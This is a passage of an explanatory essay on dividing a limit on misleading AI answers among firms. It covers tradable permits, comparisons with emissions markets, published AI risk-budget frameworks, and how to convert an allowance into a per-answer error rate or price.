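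A regulator might also consider capacity, requiring larger cuts from a rich developer than from a struggling one even if their systems were equally inaccurate. This would keep small firms in business, but the public would get worse answers from them.

### Letting firms trade

With *tradable permits*, the firms that pay for cuts need not be the ones that make them. The regulator issues 6 permits, each allowing one unit of misleading output, and divides them among firms by any rule it chooses. Firms can then buy and sell them. A firm will sell a permit if it can cut a unit for less than the permit price, and buy one if it can't.

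Suppose the regulator uses proportional division, so A starts with 3 permits. Trading stops when the price is 4.57, because at that price no system can save money by cutting or emitting a little more. A sells 0.23 permits to C and 0.06 to B, a total of 0.29. A, B and C end up at 2.71, 1.86 and 1.43 units. This is the cheapest division, and the regulator didn't have to ask about anyone's costs to reach it.

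The final outputs are the same whichever rule the regulator starts with, but the rule greatly changes each firm's costs after it buys or sells permits.

| Initial division of permits | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to present output | 3.92 | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| Equal awards | 8.49 | 1.96 | −1.31 |
| Equal cuts | 0.87 | 3.48 | 4.79 |
| Talmud rule | 1.63 | 4.24 | 3.27 |
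| Proportional to answers | −1.96 | 5.22 | 5.88 |

Every row adds up to 9.14. A negative cost is a profit, so under equal awards C's owner earns more from selling permits than it spends on reducing errors. The regulator could instead auction all 6 permits and collect about 27.4 from the firms. That avoids rewarding anyone for past conduct, but firms would strongly oppose it, since they would pay for their remaining errors as well as for the cuts they make.

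Trading has worked for some pollutants. The American sulphur dioxide programme cut emissions at a lower cost than most people had predicted. The EU's carbon market started badly in 2005 because governments handed out too many free permits, and the price of the first batch fell almost to zero by 2007. Most power generators now have to buy their permits at auction.

A market in misleading answers would be harder to run. American power stations had to install instruments that measured their emissions continuously, whereas an auditor would have to estimate B's misleading answers from a sample. If the auditor checked 10,000 of B's answers and found 12.4 percent of them misleading, the true rate could easily be 0.65 percentage points higher or lower. That margin is about 0.1 units, which is more than B bought in the example. Disagreement among auditors about what counts as misleading would add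 to the uncertainty.

Permits also have to be interchangeable. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a misleading article from C might have four readers while an answer from A has one. In that case, the trades above would leave total output at 6 units but add about 0.7 million misleading readings. If the regulator knew the number of readers, it could require C to hold four permits for each unit. It would be better to measure readings instead of output from the start, but that is harder.

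Three firms may be too few for a competitive market, especially when one holds half the permits. A's owner could refuse to sell to C's owner in the hope of driving that firm out of business. The regulator could keep some permits back and sell them at regular auctions, so that no firm depends on a rival for permits.

### What AI risk budgets divide now

Some writers on AI safety already use the word "budget", though for divisions on a smaller scale. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first set a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In one fictional example, the chance of an AI system causing more than $500 million of economic damage must stay below 1 percent a year. The developer can then "spend" this budget on different capabilities. A developer that wants to concentrate on coding might allot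 a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks and less to everything else.

The developer also needs signs that it is staying within budget. Campos and colleagues pair a capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking skills, with a minimum level of protection. If the model crosses the threshold and the developer can't provide that protection, development has to stop.

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but the budget in their example is for one developer. Since risks from different developers can add up, someone would have to divide society's tolerance among developers before any developer could divide its share among capabilities.

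Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go down another level and divide the budget of a single system:

total budget = budget for datasets + budget for hardware + budget for models and algorithms

Nobody can observe these three risks directly, so the proposed monitoring software predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and estimates which component is probably responsible for any difference. It can then restrict the use of that component. Banerjee and Raju treat the division as a first approximation because the components affect one another. They also mention that one could add a term for interactions among several AI systems.

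Their scheme requires each component to stay within its own budget, even if the total is fine. A, B and C could be held to the same rule or allowed to trade. If A emits 3.5 units against an allowance of 3, and C emits 0.5 against 1.2, the total is still within 6. A strict rule would penalize A anyway, while a trading scheme would let A buy permits from C.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the American regulator of rocket launches replaced separate risk limits with a pooled one. The old rules set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, which were explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The new rules set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall level hardly changed, but a launch company with little toxic fuel can now accept more risk from debris. Pooling is easy when one company controls all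 the sources of risk, but three competitors would need permits, or some other way to decide who may use the part of the limit that others leave unused.

### Who sets the total, and what happens when someone exceeds it?

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos et al. give the example of aviation, where the US regulator, not the airlines, set the limit for catastrophic failures at one in a billion flight hours. This seems right for public information too, but a government that limits misleading statements also needs someone to define "misleading", and the government has an obvious interest in how that is defined. Elected politicians could set the total limit and leave the measuring to an independent body.

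Koessler and colleagues also warn that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for limits on risk to determine decisions, so for now the limits should only inform them. They want regulators to include harms that are hard to measure, such as disinformation, but only once suitable measures exist. A strict legal limit of 6 units would therefore be premature. A published target of 6 units, with provisional shares and regular audits, would let regulators find out whether they can measure compliance before they penalize firms for not complying.

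The regulator also has to decide which effects count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only first-order effects, such as harm to the person using the system. That would make the limit much simpler to apply, but it might leave out the general loss of trust that makes misleading output a public problem.

The reserve for newcomers and the margin of safety described earlier would leave A, B and C with 2.25, 1.35 and 0.9 units under proportional division. A larger reserve makes it easier for a better product to enter the market but forces existing firms to cut more to make room for products that may never appear. The regulator could release any unused reserve at the end of each year, or let new firms buy permits from old ones. Giving every newcomer the same free allowance would be a mistake, because existing firms would set up new companies to collect it.

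An open-weight model may have no operator who can hold an allowance. If C were such a model and the regulator exempted it and subtracted its 2 units from the total, A's and B's allowances under proportional division would fall from 3 and 1.8 units to 2.5 and 1.5. The regulator could instead give C's allowance to the companies that run it for other people, since a firm that rents out access to C controls it much as A's owner controls A. It could also require C's developer to hold permits for the model's expected lifetime output before releasing it. These permits would need to include a generous margin, because the developer couldn't recall the model if the estimate was too low. Neither approach covers someone who runs C on a home computer, but one such person probably produces little of the total.

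Finally, a firm may exceed its share. Suppose A emits 4 units instead of 3, which would bring the total to 7. The regulator could make B and C cut their combined 3 units to 2, which protects the total but lets A take their allowances by breaking the rules. It would usually be better to cover the excess from the reserve and deduct it, with a penalty, from A's allowance the following year. The EU's carbon market works somewhat like this, because a firm with too few permits pays a fine and still has to hand over the missing ones later.

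This delay matters more for some harm functions than for others. In the accelerating case, one extra unit raises harm from 3.6 to 4.9 for a year, and a cut the next year can make up for some of it. In the threshold case, if total output were about to reach the 8 units at which trust collapses, a cut the next year would not help. The regulator would then have good reason to order everyone to cut output immediately and decide afterwards how to divide the burden.

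### From a share to a rule that one system can follow

The owner of a chatbot has to translate an allowance of 3 million misleading answers a year into a standard that applies to each answer. The chatbot cannot follow the allowance directly because it answers one person at a time and normally cannot tell how many misleading answers it has given in other conversations, let alone how many B and C have given.

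The first step is to divide the allowance by the number of answers the owner expects its system to give. The result is the system's maximum error rate.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present error rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Proportional to present output | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Equal awards | 4% | 13.3% | 40% |
| Equal cuts | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Talmud rule | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| Least total cost | 5.4% | 12.4% | 28.6% |
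| Proportional to answers | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Some of the rules in the table would look odd to a user. Under equal awards, C may keep giving wrong answers 40 percent of the time, while A must cut its error rate to 4 percent. Dividing the limit in proportion to answers is the only rule in the table that holds every system to the same standard, and it is the easiest to explain to the public.

The owner only has to watch its own usage to stay within its limit. If A's use grows by half, its permitted error rate under proportional division falls from 6 percent to 4 percent, whatever B and C do. With shares based on answers, the regulator would have to recalculate the common rate whenever total use changed, but it could publish the new rate without revealing any company's data.

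The second step is to decide how the system should behave when it is unsure. Suppose 40 million of A's answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 5 percent, and 10 million are to hard ones, with an error rate of 30 percent. A then makes 2 million errors on easy questions and 3 million on hard ones. If A declined to answer two-thirds of the hard questions, it would avoid 2 million errors and meet its proportional allowance of 3 units, but it would also withhold about 4.7 million correct answers. Checking a source when unsure would be better than declining, if the checks caught enough errors to justify the extra work.

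A permit price offers a way to decide this. At a price of 4.57 (in units of $10,000) per million misleading answers, each misleading answer costs the owner about 4.6 cents. A question with a 30 percent chance of a misleading answer has an expected cost of about 1.4 cents, and one with a 5 percent chance costs about 0.2 cents. If a reliable check costs 1 cent, the system should check the first answer but not the second. A doesn't need to see B's and C's output, because they affect this decision only through the price.

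Both methods assume that the system can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If it is confident about most of its mistakes, a rule about unsure answers will miss them. The owner would need to compare the system's estimates with audit results and adjust the rule, perhaps every few weeks. A single price also makes a wrong football score as expensive as a wrong dose of medicine, so the regulator might charge more for some subjects.

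Some developers have already published rules that reflect the scale at which their systems work. Anthropic notes in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that every copy of a model has the same weights, so consistent mistakes compound. It also asks Claude to imagine the range of people who might plausibly send a message, and to choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them for manipulation at scale or for eroding participation in civic life.

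Thinking in policies does much of what a shared limit requires, because it makes a model treat a small chance of error as a large number of errors. But it covers only one company's model. A policy that is best for everyone who messages Claude might still be too lax if ten other companies' models also followed it, and a model can't tell from a conversation how many others there are. Whoever is responsible for the total has to give the model a number, such as an error rate or a price.
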